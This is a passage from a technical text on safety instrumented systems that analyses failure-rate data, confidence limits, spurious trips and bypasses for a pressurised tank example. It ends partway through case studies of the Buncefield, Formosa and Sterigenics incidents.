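Published comparisons of predicted and field failure rates mostly come from exida. For example, its *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 5* compares FMEDA predictions for 35 transmitter designs with field data on pressure transmitters from OREDA and the chemical company Dow. The predictions all come from the same technique but vary widely because some designs are stronger than others. Cheaper products may lack protective components and so have higher failure rates.

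For sensor and valve assemblies, exida's *Comparing FMEDA Predicted Failure Rates to OREDA* reports that predicted and field rates are generally similar as long as the comparison is appropriate, though exida produces such predictions for manufacturers. exida's *OREDA Data vs. FMEDA Data* points out that a prediction applies to one product, while a field database often combines good and bad designs to get enough data. exida's *Statistical Verification of FMEDA Predicted Failure Rates* made a more direct check by comparing predicted and field rates for the same model of gate valve. Using OREDA records of 60 valves, it found that the prediction agreed with the field data. However, the comparison covered the total failure rate, and a prediction can get the total right but still put too few failures in the hidden dangerous category, which determines the PFD.

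Certifiers also disagree with each other. In one case described by exida, a TÜV Italia report gave a failure rate about a tenth of exida's own. exida suspected different assumptions but found none stated in the report. If the tank's designer could choose between two such figures for the valve, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the function's PFD would be 0.0114 with the first and 0.0035 with the second. The designer could reach SIL 2 by choosing the second certificate, without changing any equipment or testing more often.

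SINTEF often finds that manufacturers' failure rates do not match operating experience. It says this is because manufacturers tend to exclude systematic failures that arise during installation, commissioning and operation. SINTEF includes these failures in its own rates because it considers them inevitable.

Even a large field database can be a poor guide to a single plant. SINTEF's records for level transmitters contain 57 hidden dangerous failures in 30 million hours. That is 1.9 per million hours, nearly twice the rate of 1.0 in its 2013 handbook. The 90% confidence interval is narrow, from 1.5 to 2.4, but the rates at the nine facilities ranged from 1.1 to 7.2. Chance explains part of this spread, since the highest rate comes from only two failures. But one facility had seven failures in 6.7 million hours and another had five in 0.95 million, and their 90% intervals, about 0.5 to 2.0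 and 2.1 to 11, do not overlap. The narrow interval therefore describes the average of the nine facilities, and the rate at another plant could fall well outside it.

The application seems to matter as much as the device. Displacer transmitters, which measure level through the buoyancy of a submerged body, had 0.7 failures per million hours, compared with 3.2 for transmitters that measure a pressure difference. SINTEF notes that companies often use displacers in fairly simple storage tanks, where foam is less of a problem. A displacer in a foaming process might therefore fail more often than the 0.7 rate suggests.

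### What two failures can show

Suppose the failure rate for the tank's valve comes from a record of two hidden failures in one million valve-hours, which is about three years of operation for 38 valves. The best estimate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but valves with a much higher rate could easily have produced the same record by chance.

An upper confidence limit measures how much luck would be needed. At a true rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, the expected number of failures is 3.6, and there is a 30% chance of seeing two or fewer. This rate is the 70% upper limit. At 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ the chance falls to 10%, which makes it the 90% upper limit. For x failures in T hours and a confidence level C, the formula is

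upper limit = χ²(C, 2x + 2) / (2T)

Here χ²(C, 2x + 2) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2x + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. Statistical tables and spreadsheets provide it. The formula uses the chi-square distribution because, at a constant failure rate, the time until a given number of failures follows that distribution after rescaling. Two failures give six degrees of freedom, for which the values are 7.23 at 70% and 10.64 at 90%. Dividing these by two million hours gives the limits above.

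The table shows what they mean for the tank, with the sensor and logic unit at their assumed rates.

| Rate used for the valve | λDU per hour | Valve's PFD, yearly test | Function's PFD, yearly test | Function's PFD, six-monthly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 70% upper limit | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 90% upper limit | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

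With six-monthly tests, the function is in SIL 2 at the best estimate and at the 70% limit, but only in SIL 1 at the 90% limit, so the required confidence level can determine the SIL. *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024) cites a recommendation in Part 2 of IEC 61508 to use a 70% estimate. Route 2H, which replaces the safe failure fraction with field data, requires 90%. According to SINTEF's summary, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires data that are credible, traceable, documented and justified, with field feedback from similar devices in a similar environment.

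More operating experience brings the upper limits closer to the estimate. Twenty failures in ten million hours give the same rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, with upper limits of only 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A million hours without a failure gives limits of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, so even that isn't enough to show with 90% confidence that the valve is as good as assumed. The tank's single valve would take 114 years to accumulate a million hours.

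### What a confidence limit leaves out

The chi-square limit covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of a number in the calculation. It assumes that failures occur independently at one constant rate and that all of them have been counted.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations describe the equipment. For the tank, replacing a perfect proof test with one that misses a tenth of the valve's faults raised the function's PFD by 69%, with the same failure rates. Assumptions also affect how failures are counted. At one facility, SINTEF removed seven repeated or common cause failures of displacer transmitters and counted the remaining two. That is sensible if, for instance, several reports describe a single fault that nobody properly fixed. But only three displacer failures were left in the whole database, and counting the other seven would have raised the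 rate from 0.7 to 2.4 per million hours, above the published 90% interval's upper limit of 1.9.

Completeness uncertainty comes from what the calculation omits, such as a trip point set above the pressure at which the tank bursts. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If a manufacturer's records never include installation mistakes, another ten million hours of records will only narrow the interval around a rate that is too low.

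### Updating the rate in operation

Once a plant is running, its operators can check the assumed failure rates against their own experience. Hauge and Lundteigen suggest doing this about every three years. The latest version of their guideline, SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), also includes methods for updating failure rates and optimising test intervals.

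Under the 2008 edition, a plant can rely on its own data alone once the number of failures multiplied by the operating hours exceeds three million. At about that point, the upper end of the 90% interval is no more than three times the estimate. For the record of two failures in a million hours, the product is only two million, so the plant has to combine the record with the rate assumed in design.

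It does so by Bayesian updating, which treats the failure rate as uncertain, starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The user has to say how much to trust the design rate by giving a second, more conservative value. If this is twice the design rate, which is the default for most equipment, the formula reduces to

updated rate = (1 + failures observed) / (1/design rate + hours observed)

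The design rate then has the same weight as one failure in 1/λDU hours of operation, which is 500,000 hours for the tank's valve.

In Hauge and Lundteigen's example, a plant has 35 blowdown valves with a design failure rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The valves had one hidden failure in three years, or about 920,000 valve-hours, which gives a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Combining the design rate with the plant's data gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Including the design rate keeps one lucky or unlucky period from moving the estimate too far.

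Vatn's procedure has more stages. It starts from a generic database, adds the manufacturer's data and then the plant's own, and each time uses a 70% estimate from the resulting distribution. At each update, earlier evidence loses a tenth of its weight, because equipment ages and plants eliminate known causes of failure. Vatn also wants staff to look for the root cause of each failure, not just repair it.

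An overly optimistic prior can do harm. Vatn suggests treating a manufacturer's single figure as if it came from two to four observed failures. If the figure for the tank's valve is 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with a weight of three failures, it counts as 15 million hours of experience and outweighs both the generic estimate and the plant's own record. After two failures in a million hours, the average estimate is still about 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fifth of the rate observed at the plant.

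Hauge and Lundteigen's formula guards against this by setting a minimum conservative value of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for field equipment, however low the design rate is. With the same optimistic figure as the design rate, their method gives about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is closer to the plant's own record but still well below it.

### When to change the test interval

Because the PFD is proportional to the failure rate times the test interval, a valve that fails half as often as expected can go twice as long between tests. Plants tend to test equipment in batches, at intervals such as six, twelve or twenty-four months, so they usually choose between halving the interval, doubling it and leaving it unchanged.

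Under Hauge and Lundteigen's rule, a plant may consider doubling the test interval if its observed failure rate is less than half the design rate and the whole 90% confidence interval is below the design rate. It must halve the test interval if the observed rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval is above the design rate. The table applies the rule to 38 valves like the tank's, which together can be expected to have two hidden failures in three years. Rates are per million hours.

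| Failures in three years | Observed rate | Combined with design rate | 90% interval for observed rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 to 2.3 | Keep |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 6.3 | Keep |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.97 to 10.5 | Keep |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 to 11.8 | Halve |

The rule requires more frequent tests only once the plant has had three times the expected number of failures. Five failures fall just short of that threshold, although they suggest a failure rate two and a half times the expected one. About three and a half years without a failure would be enough to consider doubling the interval. Hauge and Lundteigen deliberately chose a cautious rule because they regard a change of interval as a major decision that also needs qualitative arguments. That caution protects the plant when the question is whether to test less often, but when more frequent tests may be needed,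 it keeps a possibly unreliable valve on its old schedule for longer.

Halving the test interval may not be enough either. At six failures per million hours, the valve's PFD is 0.026 with yearly tests and 0.013 with tests every six months, still above the 0.009 assumed in design. The plant would have to find out why the valves fail, or replace them.

### Test results from Norwegian installations

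Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, has collected the results of safety equipment tests since 2002 and publishes them every year in its RNNP reports on risk levels in the petroleum industry. The table combines test counts for 2025 from Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026) with averages from the English summary, Havtil (2026). The overall share is the number of failures divided by the number of tests across all installations. The mean share is the average of the installations' individual failure percentages, so a small platform counts as much as a large one. The norm is the industry's own limit.

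| Equipment | Tests in 2025 | Failures | Overall share | Mean share | Mean share, 2005–2025 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Wing and master valves, on top of wells | 18,101 | 130 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
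| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Deluge valves, for firewater | 1,940 | 22 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |

Detectors do far better than required, while several kinds of valve miss their norms. For two kinds, whether they meet the norm depends on which average is used. Riser shutdown valves, which isolate the pipes connecting a platform to the seabed, meet the norm overall but miss it by the mean share, and the reverse is true of downhole safety valves.

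These percentages are about λDU × τ, or twice the average PFD, because each test finds the faults that have built up since the last one. With an assumed λDU of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, the tank's valve should fail 1.75% of its yearly tests, close to the long-run figure of 1.9% for riser shutdown valves. The assumed rate is realistic if companies test riser valves once a year, but if they test twice a year, the riser valves' rate is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. SINTEF points out that RNNP data don't state the test intervals, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which rate is right. It adds that the data mainly cover failures found in functional tests, so the rates are too low for equipment whose faults are also found between tests.

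Fire detectors show a real improvement, or at least a change in what staff record. The number of tests fell from 59,275 in 2002 to 33,004 in 2025, and operators attribute some of the recent decline to optimised test intervals. Longer intervals should raise the share of failed tests, yet that share fell from 0.33% to 0.13%.

In 2016, the industry relaxed the norm for blowdown valve test failures from 0.5% to 1%, but the long-run mean is still twice that. In 2025, 20 of the 65 installations that tested these valves exceeded the norm. Differences between companies are also large. One operator's downhole safety valves failed 5.65% of their tests, nearly three times the norm for that valve type.

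Some of this spread is chance. An average installation carried out only 12 closure tests on riser valves in 2025, so a single failure meant that 8% of its tests failed. Even if its valves failed three times as often as the 1% norm, it would have a 69% chance of a year without failures. One year's results therefore can't show whether a single installation meets the norm, although results for the whole industry can show whether the norm is realistic.

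The reliability a safety function achieves also depends on whether staff test it on time. The backlog of preventive maintenance hours on fixed installations nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and several installations did not follow their own schedules for safety-critical work.

No type of equipment in the table has failed more than about twice as often as its norm allows, on average across the industry since 2005, and half the types have stayed within the norm. This supports using such figures to plan for a typical plant. A particular plant can be several times worse, and its own records may take many years to show it. The tank's first design misses SIL 2 by 14%, which is too small to mean much compared with these differences.

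## What does it cost when the function acts without need?

The calculations so far cover faults that stop the tank's function from acting. The function can also close the inlet while the pressure is normal, which interrupts production, forces a restart and can disturb equipment elsewhere in the plant. The integrity level does not limit how often this happens, and some measures that lower the PFD make these closures more frequent.

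### From one sensor to the whole plant

Engineers often use "spurious trip" for events of very different sizes. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) distinguish three in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*. A spurious operation is the activation of a single element without a demand, such as one sensor falsely reporting high pressure. A spurious trip occurs when enough elements activate to carry out the whole function, which closes the tank's inlet. A spurious shutdown is a partial or complete stop of the process without a demand.

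With 2oo3 voting, a false reading from one sensor is a spurious operation but doesn't close the inlet, because it takes two of the three sensors to close it. If there is only one sensor, the same reading closes the inlet, and the plant stops if it can't run without the tank.

Many spurious trips result from fail-safe design, in which equipment moves to its safe state when it loses power or a signal. For example, a spring closes the shutdown valve if the valve loses the air supply that holds it open. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the extra trips as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

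A working sensor can also cause a trip. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the examples of reflected sunlight detected as a fire and a real flame from welding. Designers may also program the logic unit to trip when a self-test finds a dangerous fault. This protects the process during the repair, but production stops.

Mistakes in the control logic can also cause spurious actuation. Pakonen et al. (2021) describe 21 design issues from Finnish nuclear projects that could lead to it, 37% of all the issues they had detected. They used model checking, in which a computer checks every way the logic can behave. Extra channels that run the same faulty logic would not prevent such a trip.

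### Two sensors or three

A k-out-of-n arrangement tolerates n − k hidden faults and k − 1 false signals. A 1oo2 pair therefore tolerates one hidden fault but no false signals, and for a 2oo2 pair the numbers are reversed. A 2oo3 arrangement tolerates one of each.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives approximate trip rates for all these arrangements. In the table, λST is the rate at which one channel signals a trip when none is needed, and MDT is the average time staff take to restore the channel. The PFD formulas come from earlier sections.

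| Arrangement | Spurious trip rate | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λST | λDU × τ / 2 |
| 1oo2 | 2 × λST | ((1 − β) × λDU × τ)² / 3 + β × λDU × τ / 2 |
| 2oo2 | 2 × ((1 − β) × λST)² × MDT + β × λST | λDU × τ |
| 2oo3 | 6 × ((1 − β) × λST)² × MDT + β × λST | ((1 − β) × λDU × τ)² + β × λDU × τ / 2 |

In a 1oo2 arrangement, either sensor can trip the function alone, so their false-trip rates add. A 2oo3 arrangement trips falsely when one sensor gives a false signal and one of the other two does the same before staff repair the first. The factor of 6 comes from the three choices for the first sensor times the two for the second. The last term, β × λST, covers causes that affect all the sensors at once.

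Suppose that each of the tank's pressure sensors gives a false high reading twice per million hours, or once in 57 years, and that a repair takes eight hours. With a λDU of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, perfect yearly tests and a β of 15% for both kinds of failure, the results are:

| Arrangement | Trips per million hours | Average time between trips | PFD of the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 2.0 | 57 years | 0.0022 |
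| 1oo2 | 4.0 | 29 years | 0.0003 |
| 2oo2 | 0.3 | 380 years | 0.0044 |
| 2oo3 | 0.3 | 380 years | 0.0003 |

Adding a second sensor in 1oo2 cuts the PFD by a factor of more than six but doubles the number of trips. Requiring both sensors to agree raises the PFD and reduces trips. The 2oo3 arrangement improves both figures with one more sensor, so designers often choose it. Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas* describes a plant where a study found that 1oo2 transmitters gave poor availability and that 2oo3 was more reliable. The plant still used 1oo2 where it met the safety requirements.

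The table is somewhat too favourable to 2oo3 because it leaves out the PDS method's factor of 2.0 for shared causes. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, also includes this factor in the formula for spurious trips. With the factor, the PFD rises to 0.0007 and the sensors cause a spurious trip once in 190 years. Both figures are still more than three times better than for a single sensor.

Nearly all the trips in the 2oo3 arrangement come from shared causes. If false readings were independent, the sensors would cause a trip about once in 600,000 years. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (Qi, Kan and colleagues, 2020) also finds that common cause failures account for most spurious trips from sensors and logic units.

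The result therefore depends heavily on β. With a β of 5% instead of the 15% assumed here, the 2oo3 sensors would cause a trip about once every 1,140 years. The 15% comes from data on dangerous failures, and Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the checklist in IEC 61508 may not suit false activations, because these can have different causes. For instance, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing, but it cannot make the valve close too early.

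Two valves in the same pipe are always 1oo2, so designers cannot choose their voting as they can with sensors. If each valve closes without need three times per million hours, a second valve doubles the rate to six. Not counting trips caused by the logic unit, the tank's original design would trip without need about once in 23 years. A design with two valves and 2oo3 sensors would do so about once in 18 years, because the extra valve adds more needless trips than the better sensors remove.

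### How the formulas changed

Ye's formulas use a single rate for each channel. If detected faults also trip the function, engineers add the rate of dangerous detected failures, λDD, to that rate. This counts each faulty sensor as a vote for a trip. Lundteigen and Rausand instead add separate terms for false activations, false demands and detected dangerous faults. They assume that detected faults trip the function only when so many channels have failed that it can no longer work.

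The table compares these assumptions for the tank's sensors and leaves out false demands. Each sensor has 1.5 detected dangerous faults per million hours in addition to its false readings.

| Arrangement | Trips per million hours if each detected fault is a vote to trip | Trips per million hours if detected faults trip only a disabled function |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1oo2 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
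| 2oo2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 2oo3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns can be right because they describe logic units with different programs. An engineer who picks a formula without checking the program could be wrong by a factor of six for a 2oo2 pair, although both formulas give the same result for 2oo3.

The formulas also differ in how they treat shared failures in a 1oo2 pair. When one cause makes both sensors signal falsely, it produces one trip rather than two, so the rate of trips from false readings should be (2 − β) × λST, or 3.7 per million hours instead of 4.0. Lundteigen and Rausand call a similar result for three sensors "slightly odd" because it implies that shared failures reduce the trip rate, but it follows from the beta-factor model. A formula from the automation society ISA adds the shared failures to the 4.0, which gives 4.3.

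Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016), in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, revised the formulas to address known weaknesses. They first worked out how to classify failures and how a failure spreads from one element to the rest of the system. Qi and colleagues then analysed the scenarios that can trip each subsystem and derived formulas for any k-out-of-n arrangement. They also used the formulas to look for arrangements that combine a low PFD with a low trip rate, so their work helps engineers choose a design as well as assess one. For 2oo3 sensors like the tank's, refinements to the formulas probably matter less than the uncertainty in β.

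### Lost production and wear

Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt*, estimate the cost of one false reading at a typical oil plant producing 5,000 barrels a day. A level sensor wrongly indicates that a drum in the flare system is too full, and the plant stops for three hours. Most of that time is spent on the restart, because staff have to reset valves by hand one at a time, at about ten minutes each. The stoppage delays 625 barrels, worth $37,500 at $60 a barrel. The plant can still sell this oil later, so they count only 25% or 75% of its value as a loss, depending on the project's expected return.

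At one false reading every ten years, the lower estimate comes to $938 a year. Upgrading to 2oo3 voting would cost $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, so it would barely pay for itself even before counting maintenance. If the sensor gave a false reading only once in 57 years, like the tank's, the upgrade would cost more than it saved on either estimate.

An unnecessary shutdown costs far more at other plants. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) puts the cost at a refinery or chemical plant easily in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 per shutdown, one false reading in 57 years costs about $5,300 a year, which would easily justify the extra sensors. Stopping and restarting also stresses equipment.

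Designers can sometimes avoid needless shutdowns without adding sensors. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a high-temperature trip at a British refinery that engineers studied in a simulation. A time delay and two set points gave the control system a chance to correct milder disturbances first, without weakening the protection. Such a delay has to fit within the process safety time, and it can't prevent a shutdown caused by a valve that closes by itself.

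### The hazards of restarting

After a needless shutdown, staff have to restart the process. During start-up they carry out many tasks at once and run many automatic systems by hand, according to a US Chemical Safety Board bulletin (CSB, 2005). Of the 38 significant incidents the board had investigated since 1998, three catastrophic ones happened during the start-up of continuous processes, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) also calls start-up "a particularly vulnerable time".

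A CSB safety digest cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The estimate goes back to a 1992 review of large property losses, and it is unclear whether "five times" refers to the rate per hour. The digest also says that most incidents happen during start-up, although plants spend little time in it. With an hourly rate five times higher, that would require plants to spend more than a sixth of their time starting up. The digest also cites a 2010 study that attributes half of refinery incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

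These figures cover start-ups of every kind, including those after long maintenance. In one of the digest's cases, an explosion killed two workers at a pesticide plant restarting after a long outage, during which the company had upgraded the control system and replaced a vessel. A restart a few hours after a false trip involves fewer changes, so it is probably less dangerous, though it is unplanned.

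Restarts could cancel out the benefit of a more reliable function. With one demand a year, changing the tank from one sensor to a 1oo2 pair prevents about 0.0019 missed demands a year. If the relief valve handles nine in ten of these, the change prevents only 0.00019 overpressures a year. It also adds 0.0175 trips a year, each followed by a restart. The second sensor would make the plant more dangerous if more than about one restart in 94 led to an equally serious accident, which is unlikely. But if a demand came only once in 100 years, the threshold would be one restart in 9,400, so needless trips matter most for functions that protect against rare events.

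### When the safe state is dangerous

OREDA classifies a failure that triggers the function as critical because it interrupts production, whereas IEC 61508 counts it as safe. The word "safe" is misleading when the unneeded action is itself hazardous. An airbag that inflates without a crash can make the driver lose control. Lundteigen adds that some chemical reactions must run to completion because stopping them early could cause a runaway, and that a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water flowing. Where no state is safe in every situation, she recommends choosing the state that suits the most critical operating mode.

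Even an ordinary valve closure can cause trouble upstream. In another scenario from Ansari and colleagues, a false level reading closes the inlet to a drum that separates liquid from gas. The compressors downstream lose their supply and stop. Gas builds up in a separator upstream because its pressure control valve is too small to release the full flow. The high-pressure trip on that separator then closes its inlet, liquid rises in the vessel upstream of it, and a third trip stops the flow into the plant. The false reading has created real demands on two safety functions, and either could fail.

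Closing the tank's inlet could have the same effect on whatever feeds it. The original design's false trips would add about 0.04 demands a year to a function that protects the upstream equipment. This increase is negligible if that function's designers assumed one demand a year, but if they assumed one in 100 years, the true rate would be more than five times their estimate.

### Setting a limit on false trips

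A function that trips needlessly every month can still qualify for SIL 3, because the PFD includes only dangerous failures. A higher level may even bring more trips, as in Lundteigen's example of a SIL 4 system that stops production more often. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function, but Ye points out that the standards contain no formula for calculating the rate and that safety engineers often ignore the requirement. Spurious trips can also undermine safety, since staff who no longer trust a function may bypass it.

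Risknowlogy's *Spurious Trip Level (STL)* proposes a separate scale for false trips, partly because of the accidents that happen during shutdown and start-up. Its *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* explains that the level depends on the average probability that the function fails safe, just as the SIL depends on the PFD. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 to below 0.1, each further level is ten times stricter, and there is no highest level. A company chooses its level according to what a trip would cost. In an example calibration, a trip that costs €100,000 to €500,000 requires level 1, and one that costs €20 million to €50 million requires level 6.

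A common scale could help buyers compare products, but a maximum trip rate is more precise. In the tank example, a single sensor and a 1oo2 pair both reach level 1 if the probability refers to one year, even though the pair trips twice as often.

The example calibration also becomes much too strict for expensive trips. At level 1, the expected loss can reach €50,000 a year. At level 6, the probability of a trip must be below one in a million, which limits the expected loss to €50 a year. The tank's 2oo3 sensors, which trip once in 380 years, reach only level 2.

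## What happens to the budget when people switch the function off?

A function cannot act while it is bypassed. If staff bypass it for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, this adds 0.01 to its PFD, which is the whole allowance for SIL 2. For the tank's function with six-monthly tests, the PFD rises from 0.0057 to about 0.0156, so the function misses a demand once in 64 years instead of once in 176. The design documents still show SIL 2 because their calculation covers only faults.

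| Level | Upper limit for the PFD | Yearly bypass time that uses up the whole limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 876 hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 88 hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 9 hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 53 minutes |

Hidden faults already use more than half of the failure budget for the tank's safety function, so bypassing the function for about 38 hours a year is enough to drop it to SIL 1.

These figures assume that demands are equally likely at any time, but staff may bypass a function just when demands are most likely. Suppose the tank's pressure swings widely during start-up, so staff bypass the function for the eight hours a year that start-ups take. Averaged over the year, the bypass adds less than 0.001 to the PFD. But if one demand in ten comes during start-up, the function misses more than one demand in ten, which is too many even for SIL 1.

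### Kinds of bypass

Most bypasses have an ordinary purpose. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, mentions start-up, changes between process stages, testing, repair and the replacement of faulty instruments. Four common kinds are:

| Kind | What staff do | Legitimate reason | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
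| Maintenance override | Make the logic unit ignore a sensor, or keep a valve from closing | To test or repair a device while the process runs | Staff forget to end it |
| Start-up override | Suspend a trip until the process reaches normal conditions | A low-pressure trip would otherwise stop an empty plant from ever starting | It stays on after start-up |
| Forced signal | Replace a live signal with a fixed value | To check the program or replace a sensor | The reading looks normal whatever the pressure |
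| Raised trip point | Move the limit further from the normal range | To allow a temporary operation at a higher but still safe pressure | The function passes its tests but acts too late |

Engineers used to reject forced signals in safety systems altogether. According to the consultancy Kenexis, they now accept them for maintenance, under strict procedures and access controls.

Staff can set a bypass with a key switch or through software. Elliott objects that anybody can turn a switch, that staff may pick the wrong one, and that it leaves no record of who used it. Software can keep one, but it writes directly to the safety system, so a software fault could also disable a function. Schneider Electric sells bypass software, which may explain why Elliott prefers it.

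### What IEC 61511 requires

The 2016 edition, as Elliott quotes it, tells designers to minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present. Locks or passwords must keep unauthorised people from using the bypasses that remain. Operators must be able to see critical information about the safety system, which may include a signal that a function is in bypass. A note suggests automatic time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses, but the standard doesn't require either.

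The process may continue during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before ending it, and how long it may last. Hauge and Lundteigen add that staff should log every bypass and tell the next shift. They also want precautions against mistakes in setting and ending a bypass, because such mistakes can leave a function disabled.

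The trade site Instrumentation Tools describes compensating measures as replacing the missing function with either redundant equipment or administrative controls. An operator watching the pressure gauge could not adequately replace the tank's function, because the pressure rises too fast for a person to respond. Staff would have to stop the inflow or slow it enough to give an operator time to act. Otherwise the only protection left is the relief valve, which fails one time in ten, and during the bypass overpressures occur at a rate of one in ten years, a hundred times the target.

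Hauge and Lundteigen include bypasses longer than eight hours among the data a plant should collect. That threshold is too high for the tank, because eleven bypasses of just under eight hours each would go uncounted and still use up nearly the whole SIL 2 allowance. A plant therefore needs to record the total hours and compare them with the design documents, which sometimes assume that staff will bypass a certain function only briefly or never.

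### Buncefield: a test left the switch disabled

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A gauge showed supervisors the level, and a separate high-level switch was meant to close the incoming pipelines and sound an alarm if the tank got too full. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so its own alarms never sounded. The high-level switch didn't respond either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and shortly after 06:00 the vapour exploded.

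*Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, explains how the switch was disabled. The switch worked only when its test lever was horizontal. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering it would have tested a switch that detects low levels, but on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, didn't make clear that it was essential. The installers apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in the lowest position or fall into it.

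Nobody had decided to disable the function. The site's staff didn't know they had to secure the lever after each periodic test, so the test could create a hidden fault. The next test wouldn't reveal it, because raising the lever would set off the alarm as usual. The written procedures for filling tanks lacked detail and gave no guidance on when, if ever, staff could fill a tank past its high-level alarms.

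Depot staff had also knowingly run tanks without this protection. In early April 2004 they knew that Tank 912's previous switch wasn't working, but they kept using the tank until a replacement switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a switch. Averaged over twenty years, these periods add about 0.012 and 0.038 to the PFD, so neither tank could have met SIL 2 over that time even if its switch had otherwise been perfect. The gauge on Tank 912 also stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the explosion, which made demands on the switch much more likely.

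The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because it happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. SHP's *Need to maintain operations outweighed safety, Buncefield report reveals* puts the total cost at over £1 billion. A court fined five companies about £4.35 million in total, including £1,000 each for TAV and the installer.

### Formosa: a bypass without permission

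The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. An interlock, a control that blocks an unsafe action, kept each reactor's bottom valve shut when the pressure was above 10 psi. A previous owner, Borden Chemical, had added a bypass for emergencies. If the pressure rose too high, operators could connect an air hose directly to the valve to open it and let the contents flow into an empty reactor. Operators needed a supervisor's permission to do this, but the supervisor didn't have to be present.

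On 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning one of the reactors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably went to the wrong one and tried to drain what he thought was cleaning water. The valve wouldn't open because this reactor was running and its pressure was about 70 psi. He may have thought the valve was faulty, and he connected the emergency hose without asking. The reactor's pressure and temperature readings were on the floor above, and operators didn't normally carry radios. The explosion killed five workers, seriously injured three and destroyed much of the plant.

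The company had ample warning. A 1992 hazard study recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key, but the plant adopted neither measure. About two months before the explosion, an operator used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor by mistake. The company retrained its operators and set a 1 April deadline for a safer design, but staff couldn't agree on the design.

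The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks a layers of protection analysis would probably have given the interlock no credit, because the bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable. The hardware's probability of failure on demand (PFD) would then have been irrelevant, because protection really depended on a written rule that operators had already broken.

### Sterigenics: a bypass with permission

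Sterigenics sterilised medical products in Ontario, California, with ethylene oxide, a gas that can explode at concentrations above 2.6% in air. After each cycle, the control system flushed the chamber several times with nitrogen or air. Flushing was essential because opening the chamber door sent the remaining gas to a pollution control device with an open flame. Skipping a step required a manager's password.

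On 19 August 2004, technicians looking for a fault in one chamber ran a final calibration cycle with no products inside. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) reports that they were eager to get the chamber back into service and asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the flushing. They believed that pumping out the chamber once had already removed the explosive gas. The supervisor agreed and told one of them the password.

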